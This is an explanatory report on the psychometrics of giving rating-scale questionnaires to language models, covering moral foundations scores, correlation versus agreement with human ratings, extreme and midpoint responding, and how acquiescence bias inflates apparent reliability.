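# Language model answers on rating scales as measurements of values and moral judgment

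## What is a rating scale meant to measure, and how is one given to a language model?

A rating scale is a set of ordered answers, such as 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), from which a respondent picks one. Psychologists use questionnaires with these scales to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as attitudes, personality and moral concerns. An answer on such a scale is called a Likert rating, after the American psychologist Rensis Likert. This report uses the term for all such ratings, including ratings of how wrong an act is. Researchers have recently given the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and have often treated the resulting numbers as measurements of the model's values.

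*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers, half of them from 2024, that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one had models give verdicts on cases, in formats that included Likert ratings. The framework these papers used most was moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists. The theory divides people's moral intuitions into a handful of kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity (also called purity) and, in some versions, liberty.

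*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) applied the theory to models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each model read short descriptions of bad behaviour and rated them. In one, a girl laughs at another student who forgets her lines at a school play. The model had to answer with a single digit, from 0 (not at all wrong) through 2 (somewhat wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). The descriptions came from *Moral foundations vignettes* (Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues, 2015), in which about 30 people rated each one. The description of the laughing girl got an average rating of 2.4, and 73% of the raters said her behaviour was wrong because of harm or lack of care.

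Kirgis concluded from such digits that most models take violations of care, fairness and liberty more seriously than people do, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less seriously. Getting from the digits to that conclusion takes many steps.

### From single answers to a score

Each statement, question or scenario on a questionnaire is an item. Researchers use a set of items to measure a construct, such as concern about harm. A respondent's unobserved place on that construct is called the latent position. One item is a poor guide to it, because someone may be untroubled by the scenario about the girl in the school play and still care a great deal about cruelty to animals. Researchers therefore combine the answers to several items.

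The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ; Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008), for example, has six items for each of five moral foundations (liberty was added later). In the first half, respondents rate how relevant certain considerations are when they decide what is right, such as whether someone was cruel, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the second half, they rate their agreement with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue", also from 0 to 5. The score for each foundation is the sum of its six answers, so a person who answers 4, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2 to the care items scores 23 out of 30. The average politically moderate American scores 20.2. Some researchers then divide the sum by six to return to the 0–5 scale, as in the study protocol *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action*.

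Adding the answers makes sense only if a higher number always indicates more of the construct. Agreement indicates more of the construct on a forward-keyed item and less on a reverse-keyed item. "Other people's suffering is no concern of mine" would be a reverse-keyed item for care, and a researcher would flip the answer before adding it, so that 5 became 0 and 4 became 1. Test designers often mix the two kinds because some respondents agree with whatever they read, a habit that psychologists call acquiescence. These respondents score at the top of a test with only forward-keyed items, but near the middle of one with equal numbers of each kind.

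The MFQ has no reverse-keyed items, and its scoring instructions contain no step for flipping an answer. *Remapping the foundations of morality*, a statistical study of the questionnaire, also notes that all items score in one direction. Its model of British participants' answers fitted well only with an added factor that pushed all thirty items up or down together. That factor may be acquiescence or a real difference in how much people moralise, and it is hard to tell which with this questionnaire. The successor, the MFQ-2, has no reverse-keyed items either. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) scores its 36 items by averaging six raw answers per foundation. The vignettes are also one-directional, since every moral vignette describes a violation and a higher number always means more concern.

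Both the MFQ and the vignettes include crude safeguards. The MFQ has two unscored items to catch careless respondents, one about the moral relevance of being good at math. The vignettes include harmless oddities, such as a woman drinking her coffee with a spoon, which people rate about 0.2 on average. Most of the models Kirgis tested rated them roughly 0, so those models were not giving everything high ratings. These checks would miss a milder bias towards one side of the scale. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites work in which models agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts.

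Reliability is the consistency of scores. Scores should come out much the same on a second occasion and with a differently worded version of the test, and the items within a test should agree with one another. For agreement among items the usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items, and the variances are taken across respondents. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. If they are strongly positively correlated, the total varies far more and alpha approaches 1. Researchers conventionally want an alpha of at least .70. Among 840 American and Indian respondents, Atari and colleagues found alphas of .78 to .86 for three of the five foundations on the original MFQ, but .66 for care and .64 for fairness, so the care and fairness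 scores are somewhat unreliable even in people.

Alpha is also awkward to use on a model, because it needs respondents who differ. Ten repeated answers from the same model differ only by chance. Across many models, if some tended to agree with statements more than others did, scores on all the items would rise and fall together, and alpha would be high because of that tendency rather than because the items measure the same thing.

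Validity is how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the construct. For people, the MFQ has a fair amount of support. In work that Atari and colleagues review, care scores are associated with empathy, and purity scores with disgust sensitivity and religious attendance. Clifford and colleagues kept only vignettes for which at least 60% of raters named the intended foundation, then showed that people's MFQ scores predicted their ratings of the matching vignettes. This evidence from people does not automatically carry over to models. Kirgis made one check of this kind by correlating the foundation scores across models. The results give partial support at best, because loyalty, authority and sanctity correlated with one another, as the theory predicts, but care and fairness, which should also correlate, did not do so strongly.

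On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning, so a 3 is more wrong than a 2 by some unspecified amount. On an interval scale, equal gaps between numbers stand for equal differences, as with degrees Celsius. Taking an average of 2.4 treats the scale as interval. This assumes that the step from "not too wrong" to "somewhat wrong" is as large as the step from "very wrong" to "extremely wrong", which the wording does not guarantee.

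### Describing oneself, judging an act, scoring a text

A rating can be about the model, about an act or about a piece of writing, and researchers draw different conclusions in each case.

Respondents to the MFQ describe themselves, and researchers usually take the answers to show which values the respondents hold. This reads too much into the answers even for people. As Clifford and colleagues point out, someone may believe that harm matters enormously and still not judge harmful acts harshly. They quote the questionnaire's designers, who called the relevance ratings "self-theories about moral judgment". Some items barely make sense for a model, such as "I am proud of my country's history", which presupposes that the respondent has a country.

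In the vignettes, the respondent judges someone else's act, and the ratings are meant to show what the respondent considers wrong. This format suits a model better because it requires no self-knowledge. Its weakness is that each vignette is a single sentence of 14 to 17 words that makes the wrongdoing obvious. Snoswell and colleagues found the same weakness in almost all the tests they surveyed. A high rating shows that the model condemns an act once someone has pointed it out, but not whether it would notice the act in a long email thread.

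A researcher may also have a model rate a thousand newspaper comments for how strongly each appeals to loyalty. These ratings are meant to measure the comments. According to Lin, researchers should check them against human coders' ratings or another accepted standard, using texts that played no part in tuning the prompt. A model could pass this test with any moral outlook or none, so passing is not evidence about the model's own values. Lin calls it a category error to base claims about a model's psychology on evidence that it works as a tool.

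### Getting a number out of a model

A researcher who gives a questionnaire to a language model has to choose how many items the model sees at once. In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) distinguish three arrangements: a fresh conversation for every item, one conversation in which the items arrive in turn, and a single prompt with all the items together. They compared these on 16 questions about warmth towards social groups, with ten models playing the parts of 7,530 American survey respondents. For the largest model, the single prompt brought the spread of answers within subgroups about 8% closer to the human data than fresh conversations did, while the accuracy of individual answers hardly changed. Some smaller models did best with another arrangement.

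That comparison measured how closely the model resembled particular people, so it does not settle which arrangement is best for measuring a model's own values. In a shared conversation, the model can see its earlier answers and stay in line with them, which would make the items look more consistent than they are. Kirgis used a new conversation for each vignette, which also rules out effects of question order.

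A model's answer can also vary by chance. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it might produce next. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs should give the same digit. At ordinary temperatures the digit can vary, so researchers ask several times. Kirgis left the temperature at each provider's default and, for most models, averaged ten answers per vignette. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes repeated, independent runs of the MFQ-2 as a way to assess reliability. Repetition shows how steady a model's answers are under one wording, but the spread across ten runs differs from the spread across 30 people, each of whom has their own view.

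Where a provider reveals the token probabilities, a researcher can skip the repetition and compute the average directly. Kirgis did this for the xAI models and for OpenAI's non-reasoning models (those that answer without first working through the problem in text), using the three likeliest tokens:

score = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃

where each s is a rating and each p its probability. Suppose that for the girl in the school play a model gives 60% to "3", 20% to "2" and 10% to "4". The score is 1.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.6. The three probabilities add up to only 90%, however, and the printed formula does not correct for that. Dividing by 0.9 gives 2.89. Left uncorrected, the missing tenth has the same effect as a rating of 0, "not at all wrong". When a model is nearly certain of its answer the error is tiny, but it always runs downwards, and it can affect only two of the six providers in a study that compares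 providers.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) describes other problems with token probabilities. The model may be about to begin with "My answer is", so the probabilities at the first token are little guide to the rating that follows. Some providers return probabilities for only the top few tokens, so an answer option can be left without one. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of obtaining a closed answer across 32 million simulated responses to political surveys. They varied the order of the options and whether these were labelled with letters, and measured how often the answer stayed the same, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the larger models, first-token probabilities scored 0.27, forcing the model to output a valid option scored 0.74, and letting it write freely and then classifying the text scored 0.76. Choosing between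 greedy decoding and the default temperature made no clear difference to accuracy. The method of obtaining the answer seems to matter a good deal more, though many papers mention it only in passing.

Models sometimes decline to answer. A researcher can offer a "don't know" option, leave it out, or drop the refusals afterwards, in which case the average covers only the items the model answered. Kirgis offered no such option. The prompt also asked for the digit before any explanation, so a non-reasoning model's explanation cannot have shaped its rating.

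The rest of the prompt can also change the scores. A persona prompt gives the model a character to play. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) reports MFQ profiles, averaged over models, for a few personas picked for their large effects. One persona raised the authority and purity scores, and another lowered the scores for most of the foundations. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that the same models show different MFQ profiles in different languages, so it treats the questionnaire as a supplementary check and not as direct evidence of a model's inner moral orientation. A score describes how a model answers under a particular prompt, and applying it to the model in general requires further evidence.

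### What must hold before a score counts as a value

Suppose a model rates the girl in the school play 3.0, and the human rating is 2.4. A researcher has to make several assumptions to interpret the difference as a stronger concern about harm.

The answer must depend on what the girl did. If the answer changes when only the layout does, it at least partly measures the layout. Lin cites a study in which models' moral judgments shifted dramatically after trivial formatting changes, such as replacing "Case 1" with "(A)".

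The model and the people must also use the scale in the same way, so that "very wrong" begins at the same degree of wrongness for both. This is part of what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to the construct in the same way in every group. It can fail even between groups of people. Atari and colleagues describe earlier work in which the raw MFQ scores of Iranians and Americans were not comparable. Lin requires evidence of invariance before interpreting a difference between human and model scores, and Kirgis reports no test of it. The comparison also depends on which people set the baseline. Kirgis calls the human sample nationally representative, but Clifford and colleagues recruited only adults aged 18 to 40 for it, with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives.

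The numbers must bear averaging, or the 0.6 has no definite size.

The score must also relate in some way to how the model behaves. Snoswell and colleagues hold that a model's understanding of moral concepts does not predict whether its behaviour conforms to them. A model could rate the girl's laughter 4 and still write a joke at the classmate's expense when a user asks for one.

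## Do models use the scale as people do?

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that a language model can rate acts as people do. The study gathered 464 short scenarios that people had rated in five earlier studies, such as shouting at a waiter, stealing someone's parking space and rescuing a person from an oncoming car. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, now an old model, rated each scenario from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). Its ratings correlated .95 with the human averages, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relation and 0 means none. Earlier models, which only sorted acts into immoral or not, had reached .79.

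Dillion and colleagues called this result "just one anecdote" and pointed out that moral scenarios may be an easy case, because a model can readily pick an intentional agent, some damage and a vulnerable victim out of a text. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions compete. Unlike people, it did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

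*How are those AI participants doing anyway?* reproduces the prompt, which consisted of an instruction, four rated example scenarios drawn from a set of sixteen, and the new scenario. Such examples show a model where people tend to place things on the scale. The .95 therefore measures how well GPT-3.5 could predict people's ratings after a short demonstration, not where it would have placed the acts without one.

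### Correlation and agreement

A correlation compares two patterns of ups and downs:

r = covariance of h and m ÷ (standard deviation of h × standard deviation of m)

Here h stands for the human averages and m for the model's ratings. If the model doubled all its ratings, the covariance and the standard deviation of m would both double, so the correlation r would not change. Adding a point to every rating would not change r either. Suppose people on average rate five acts −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a model rates them −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The correlation is exactly 1, yet the ratings differ by 1.2 points on average. The model gives the lowest and highest possible ratings to acts that people find only moderately bad or good, so it cannot rate murder any lower.

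A researcher who wants to know about agreement can simply report the average gap in scale points. Another option is the concordance correlation coefficient, which penalises differences in level and spread:

concordance = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of h + variance of m + (mean of h − mean of m)²)

For the five acts this gives 2 × 4 ÷ (2 + 8 + 0) = 0.8.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises a study in *Scientific Reports*, led by Matthew Grizzard. The researchers compared 940 people's average ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with predictions from two models, the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion and colleagues had used and the later GPT-4o. The correlations were again high, but the models' predictions differed clearly from people's ratings in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral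 acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

The figure of 52 means little without the size of the gaps, because averages over many people are precise. If 940 people rate a situation and their answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% margin around the average is only about 0.13 points. A model that gave every human average rounded to the nearest whole number would still fall outside that margin about three times in four. The direction of the gaps is better evidence. Stretching, as in the example of the five acts, would make good acts look systematically better and bad acts systematically worse. Rounding cannot produce that pattern, because it pushes some ratings up and others down at random.

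The study's other comparison is weaker than it looks because it compares the models' scores with averages of human ratings. Across the 60 situations, one model gave only nine distinct scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 distinct values. If a hundred people each choose a whole number on a nine-point scale, their average can take 801 different values. Sixty averages scattered evenly over that range would take about 58 distinct values, even though each person can use at most nine. It would be fairer to count how many distinct scores individual people use.

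The finding that the models gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different does seem to hold up. Rounding to whole numbers cannot explain why a model gives two situations the same score if their human averages are more than a point apart.

### Changing the act and keeping the words

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, also worried about the .95 because the scenarios came from published studies, and these texts, or very similar ones, might have been in the models' training data. They wrote a second version of 30 scenarios, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning, sometimes with a single letter. For example, they changed cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" to cutting it off "to shave him".

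Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded set, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur, a version of that Llama model which other researchers had trained on about 10 million human answers from 160 experiments. Each model first saw a few rated examples and answered ten times. People and models were both warned that some behaviours would be strange and that the strange words were not errors.

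On the original wording, the models' ratings correlated .97 to .99 with the human ratings. But the average ratings that Schröder and colleagues report for GPT-4o-mini differ from the human averages by about 0.9 points, and are further from zero in 29 of the 30 scenarios. These differences don't support their description of the ratings as "nearly identical".

The correlation is high anyway because the set contains only clearly good and clearly bad acts. People rated sixteen of them between 2.4 and 3.4 and the other fourteen between −3.5 and −2.0. A respondent who ignored degree and gave 4 to every good act and −4 to every bad one would also correlate .99 with the human averages. The 464 scenarios also mixed moral and immoral acts, so some of the original .95 correlation must come from telling good from bad.

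The rewording separated people from models:

| Rater | Average change in rating after rewording | Correlation between original and reworded ratings | Correlation with people on reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | .54 | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.75 | .89 | .46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | .99 | .53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | .80 | .64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | .83 | .61 |

People gave an average rating of 2.60 to someone who campaigned for the release of wrongfully convicted prisoners, and −1.35 when the prisoners were rightfully convicted. GPT-4o-mini rated the two cases 3.86 and 3.81. It also rated shaving an elder (−3.82) almost as low as shaming him (−3.90). Its ratings changed more in some other cases. When someone set traps in the neighbourhood for rats instead of stray cats, its rating rose from −3.96 to −1.59, but the human average rose further, from −2.78 to 1.24.

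The human column warrants some caution. People disagreed a great deal about the reworded items, with standard deviations mostly around 2 and sometimes close to 3, so their large change partly reflects a loss of consensus. Some of them also seem to have missed the new wording, since helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection got an average rating of 1.76, on the ethical side of the scale. For Llama and Centaur, the difference from people in the second column of figures was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the fall in agreement with people was significant for all four models.

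All four models are far weaker than the strongest models of 2026, which may well distinguish "shave" from "shame". More generally, the experiment shows that a correlation of .99 on familiar scenarios guarantees little, since GPT-4o-mini reached it even though its ratings hardly depended on what some of the acts were.

### How an average can be more extreme while the answers vary less

GPT-4o-mini's ratings were more extreme than people's and much more uniform. People rated executing a squad of surrendering enemy troops −2.49 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.37, while the model answered −4 all ten times.

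On a scale with fixed ends, more extreme ratings and less varied ratings go together. Suppose ten people rate an act. Five answer −4, three answer −2 and two answer 0. Their average is −2.6 and the standard deviation is about 1.6. A model that always gave the most common answer, −4, would have an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 0. Nobody can answer below −4, so any disagreement pulls the human average towards the middle of the scale.

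Answers that lie between a and b and average m can have a variance of at most (b − m)(m − a). On a scale from −4 to 4, an average of −3.9 therefore allows a standard deviation of no more than 0.9. An average that close to the end of the scale requires nearly unanimous answers, which are common when a single model is asked ten times but rare in a large group of people.

Dillion and colleagues anticipated this problem. They wrote that a language model can act as only a single participant, and that training on many people tends to collapse their judgments into "a single modal opinion". Comparing a model's average with the average of several hundred people therefore compares one respondent with a group, and many individuals in that group would look extreme by the same standard. In the example of the ten people, half gave exactly the same answer as the model. Researchers could check whether a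 model's rating is unusual for an individual by reporting where it falls among the individual human answers, which takes no extra data.

Models also exaggerate people's preferences when there is no rating scale. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, versions of GPT-4 chose whom a self-driving car should spare. Their preferences were mostly in the same direction as people's but often much stronger. Being human rather than an animal raised the chance of being spared by more than 0.9 in these models' choices and by 0.6 in people's, and belonging to the larger group had about the same effect. Obeying the law raised it by 0.6 in the models' choices and by 0.3 in people's. So the exaggeration cannot all come from how a model interprets the labels on a scale.

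Stretching also complicates claims about which values a model holds. Suppose that on the 0-to-4 scale of wrongness, people on average rate an act of cruelty 2.8 and an act of disloyalty 1.4. A model that doubled each rating's distance from the middle of the scale would rate them 3.6 and 0.8. It would appear to give harm more weight than people do and loyalty less, though it ranks the two acts in the same order. Kirgis's results for the moral foundations follow this pattern, and stretching could account for part of them if people rate violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as milder than the others. Comparing vignettes from different foundations that have the same human average would separate the effect of stretching from a difference in values.

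### The ends and the middle in simulated surveys

Psychologists call overusing the ends of a scale "extreme responding" and overusing the middle "midpoint responding." The moral ratings discussed so far look like extreme responding. But when models fill in questionnaires on behalf of imaginary people, they mostly overuse the middle.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared real employees' answers with simulated ones. The real answers came from 263 Lithuanian employees, who rated 68 statements about their performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work, most on a five-point scale and 17 on a seven-point one. Then 37 models answered as 100 of these employees, given a profile of eleven facts about each person, such as age, education, position and the size of the organisation. Answers within one completed questionnaire varied less for simulated employees,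 with a standard deviation of 0.79 points, than for real ones, with 1.19.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė instructed the models to use the full range of the scale because several had kept answering 3 out of 5 in pilot runs. The compression they report remained despite this instruction. A simple classifier could tell any model's questionnaires from real ones almost perfectly, with a median score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It could not tell real questionnaires from those produced by a statistical generator that used the pattern of the real answers and no language model.

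This is consistent with the extreme moral ratings. Those scenarios were mostly clear cases of good or bad conduct, whereas people can usually agree to some degree with statements about work. The task also differed, because the models had to guess how someone else, such as a 34-year-old accountant, would answer instead of giving their own verdict on an act such as executing prisoners.

Someone who guesses with little information ought to give answers that vary less than the truth. The variance of any set of answers splits into two parts:

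variance of the answers = variance of the best predictions + average variance around those predictions

If a profile explained 10% of the variance in people's answers to a statement, the best possible predictions from it would have a standard deviation only about a third as large as that of the actual answers, since √0.1 is about 0.32. A good forecaster would therefore stay near the average answer. This is different from midpoint responding, which is a habit of choosing the middle of the scale regardless of what the item says.

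The second audit by the same researchers, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), suggests that the profiles carry very little information. It used the profiles of 163 real employees to predict each person's answers statistically. These predictions beat by only 1.0% a forecast based solely on how often other people gave each answer.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested 14 "decision models", a kind of language model that came on the market in autumn 2026 and returns a probability for each point on the scale instead of a written answer. To get one answer per person, they normally averaged the scale points, weighted by their probabilities, and rounded the result. If a model gives the five points of a scale probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15%, the weighted average is 3.15 and the recorded answer is 3, which leaves out the 25% probability on the two end points.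 A recorded 5 requires a weighted average of at least 4.5, so the model has to be nearly certain of a high answer. When the researchers instead averaged the full probabilities over all respondents, the result was much closer to the human distribution of answers than the rounded answers were. Some of the missing extreme answers had therefore been in the models' output before rounding removed them.

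The same audit covered 47 ordinary text-generating models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In five of ten product lines, the latest release resembled the human sample less than an earlier one did, and none of the ten improved by more than noise. The audit also corrected the first audit's treatment of reverse-keyed items, which changed the ranking of the models but not the main conclusion.

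If lack of information is the problem, giving models more of it should help. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*, had three models answer an exercise questionnaire as 19 staff members of after-school programmes. The models' answers varied less than the staff's. When the prompt included a transcript of an interview with the person, the GPT and Claude models' answers became more diverse. Interviews improved the match with the staff's answers more than demographic facts did. With 19 people this is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if the models lacked information.

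Lack of information cannot explain everything, though, as a survey on computer skills shows. *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared the answers of 6,245 Korean adults with those of 1,300 simulated people who had the same mix of age, education, region and sex, all played by OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The survey had 14 statements about doing tasks on a computer or mobile device without help, with four possible answers from "not at all" to "very much". Real people chose the lowest answer 21.5% of the time for computers and 13.7% for mobile devices, while the model chose it 0.2% and 0.3% of the time.

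Among Koreans aged 60 and over with no more than primary education, 86.3% gave the lowest answer to all seven statements about computers, so the lowest answer was the best guess on every statement for a person with that profile. None of the imaginary people in that group gave the lowest answer to all seven. Song and Hong tried dropping an instruction against stereotypes, reversing the order of the options, and adding details about the person's access to and use of devices. None of these changes made the all-lowest responses appear.

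The model avoided only the low end of the scale. On the computer statements, 11.2% of the imaginary people gave the highest answer to everything, close to the 10.7% of real people who did. An index that counts answers at both ends together would show a moderate lack of extreme answers and hide the almost complete absence of answers at the low end. Cronbach's alpha was high, at about .94, so it didn't reveal the problem either.

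In all of these studies, the models answer as somebody else. A model could avoid the ends of the scale when it answers as a pensioner but use them freely when it answers as itself, so a researcher who wants to measure the model's own values needs to check how it uses the scale without a persona.

### A model that always picks the middle

Middling answers turn up in that setting as well. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models without giving them any character to play. The questions covered such things as gender equality, climate change and the importance of tradition. The researchers asked each one 20 times, took the model's most common answer, and compared it with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. For one person and one question, the alignment score is

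alignment = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ length of the scale)

and a person's overall alignment with a model is the average over the 45 questions that all ten models answered. Richer, better educated and less religious people came out closer to the models, as did people in Scandinavia and central Europe.

The formula favors any model that stays near the middle of the scale. Suppose two people lean the same way on every question, on scales from 1 to 5, but one always answers 1 or 5 and the other always answers 2 or 4. A model that answered 3 to everything would always be two points away from the first person and one point away from the second. With a scale length of 4, their alignment scores would be 0.50 and 0.75. The second person seems to share far more of the model's values, even though its answers express none.

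Wightman and colleagues ran this test on their own data with an imaginary model that always answers at the exact centre of the scale. This model came out closer to some social groups than to others, because the groups differ in how readily they choose strong answers. The pattern differed from the one they had found for the real models, so they concluded that the use of extreme answers does not explain their main results. They acknowledged that it could affect the scores of some groups, especially with models that lean towards the middle, such as Mistral Large and a Claude Opus model (given as Opus 4.7 in the main text but Opus 4.6 in the appendix).

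If a population were spread evenly over the five answers to a question, a model that always chose the middle would get an average alignment of 0.70. One that answered at random would get 0.60, and one that always chose the same end would get 0.50. In the study, the three models with the highest overall alignment were Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.745, Mistral Large at 0.708 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.703. The researchers describe these same three models as favouring the middle. GPT-5.5 got 0.581. Real populations are not spread evenly, so the hypothetical scores are only rough benchmarks. But some of the three models' lead may come from their tendency to choose middle answers, and anyone who wants to rank models by how well they represent Europeans should first subtract the score of a model that always chooses the middle.

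## Does a model answer the item, or favour one side of the scale?

If a model always picks the middle of the scale, its answers don't reveal its values. A tendency to favour one end is harder to spot because the scores can look like strong convictions. Psychologists call this a directional response bias. The best-known form is acquiescence, a tendency to agree, but a model could also favour disagreement, high numbers or whichever option comes last.

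*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) separates a model's bias towards one side of the scale from the lasting trait that a questionnaire aims to measure. It concludes that the bias accounts for most of the differences between models.

### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues describe a respondent's answer to an item as

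answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

Keying is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Take two items about neuroticism, "I worry about things" (forward) and "I keep my cool" (reverse), on a scale from 1 to 5 with a midpoint of 3. Someone with a trait level of 4 and no bias should answer about 4 to the first item and 2 to the second. A bias of 0.5 raises both answers, to 4.5 and 2.5, whereas a higher trait level would raise the first and lower the second.

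Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, which leaves

forward mean = trait + bias

reverse mean = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias

Subtracting one line from the other cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait. Rearranging gives

trait = midpoint + (forward mean − reverse mean) ÷ 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) ÷ 2 − midpoint

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward items and 3.0 on the reverse items, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.0) ÷ 2 = 3.6, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.0) ÷ 2 − 3 = 0.6. A researcher who used only the forward items would report 4.2, and one who used only the reverse items would, after reversing the scores, report 6 − 3.0 = 3.0, the middle of the scale. With equal numbers of both kinds, the two errors cancel and the score is 3.6.

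The calculation assumes that the forward and reverse items are equally strong statements. If the forward items were mild and the reverse items harsh, a respondent without any bias might average 4.5 and 1.0, and the formula would give a bias of −0.25. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their equation leaves out such differences between items. Such a mismatch shifts the bias estimates for all respondents by a similar amount, so it distorts the estimate for a single model more than it distorts comparisons between models.

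### What Meyer and colleagues found

Researchers gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. The questionnaire covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. Forty-six models have downloadable weights and between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The other ten are proprietary and include three Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.4. Each model counted as one respondent and received each item in a new conversation.

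If respondents differ mainly in the trait, their mean answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items should correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias toward one side of the scale, the two means should correlate positively. Across the five traits, the correlations ranged from −.69 to −.82 in people and from +.61 to +.81 in models.

A correlation r converts into the share of the differences that comes from bias:

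bias share = bias variance ÷ (trait variance + bias variance) = (1 + r) ÷ 2

For neuroticism, r was +.68 in models and −.82 in people, which gives bias shares of 84% and 9%. Across the five traits, the bias share was 81% to 90% in models and 9% to 16% in people. Without the five models that gave every item the same number, the correlations in models were still +.55 to +.74, equivalent to bias shares of about 78% to 87%.

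The ten proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and fell in between on neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average of all the people, and even the proprietary models were consistently more biased than that average. They prefer this comparison because averaging removes the noise in individual answers. But the median person seems the fairer standard, because averaging also cancels people who lean towards agreement against people who lean the other way, while a single model's bias isn't cancelled.

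Larger open models had slightly less bias than smaller ones. The correlation between size and the amount of bias ranged from −.14 to −.25 across traits, and none of these correlations was statistically significant. With 46 models, a correlation has to reach about .29 to be significant, so these results don't rule out a modest decrease in bias with size.

### How bias makes a questionnaire look reliable

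Meyer and colleagues then added 24 instruments on risk-taking, some questionnaires and others tasks such as choosing between lotteries. In a lottery task, the equivalent of reverse keying is to label the risky option "A" in some problems and "B" in others. The resulting 29 instruments ranged from entirely one-directional to fully balanced.

Cronbach's alpha depends on the average correlation between an instrument's items after the reverse-keyed ones are flipped. In models, this apparent consistency fell almost in a straight line as the share of reverse-keyed items rose. The correlation between consistency and that share was −.95 across the 29 instruments, compared with −.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers looked more consistent than people's, with alphas of .85 to .96. On balanced instruments the models' consistency fell to about zero, and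 one alpha was as low as −.52.

This follows from the equation. After flipping, two items with the same keying share both the trait and the bias, so their covariance is the trait variance plus the bias variance. For two items with opposite keying, it is the trait variance minus the bias variance.

If a group of models had a trait variance of 0.01 and bias and noise variances of 0.25 each, six forward-keyed items would have an average inter-item correlation of .51 and an alpha of .86, well above the usual minimum. With three forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed items, alpha would be −.77. The high alpha shows only that some models agree with items more than others do.

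This pattern held under ten ways of questioning the models. These varied in whether the model saw earlier items, whether the researchers read its text or its token probabilities, and whether the answer options were in the usual order. The correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95. Splitting the models at the median size of 7.5 billion parameters changed the correlation by at most .09.

### What the bias share does not show

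The bias share measures how much of the variance between models comes from bias, not how biased any one model is. Suppose the standard deviation across models is 0.1 points for the trait and 0.3 for the bias. The variances are then 0.01 and 0.09, so the bias share is 0.09 ÷ 0.10, or 90%. If the standard deviations across people are 0.6 for the trait and 0.2 for the bias, their bias share is 10%. The standard deviation of the bias is only one and a half times as large for models as for people, but the bias share is nine times as large, mainly because the models differ so little in the trait. That would be unsurprising if companies all trained their models towards a similar helpful character.

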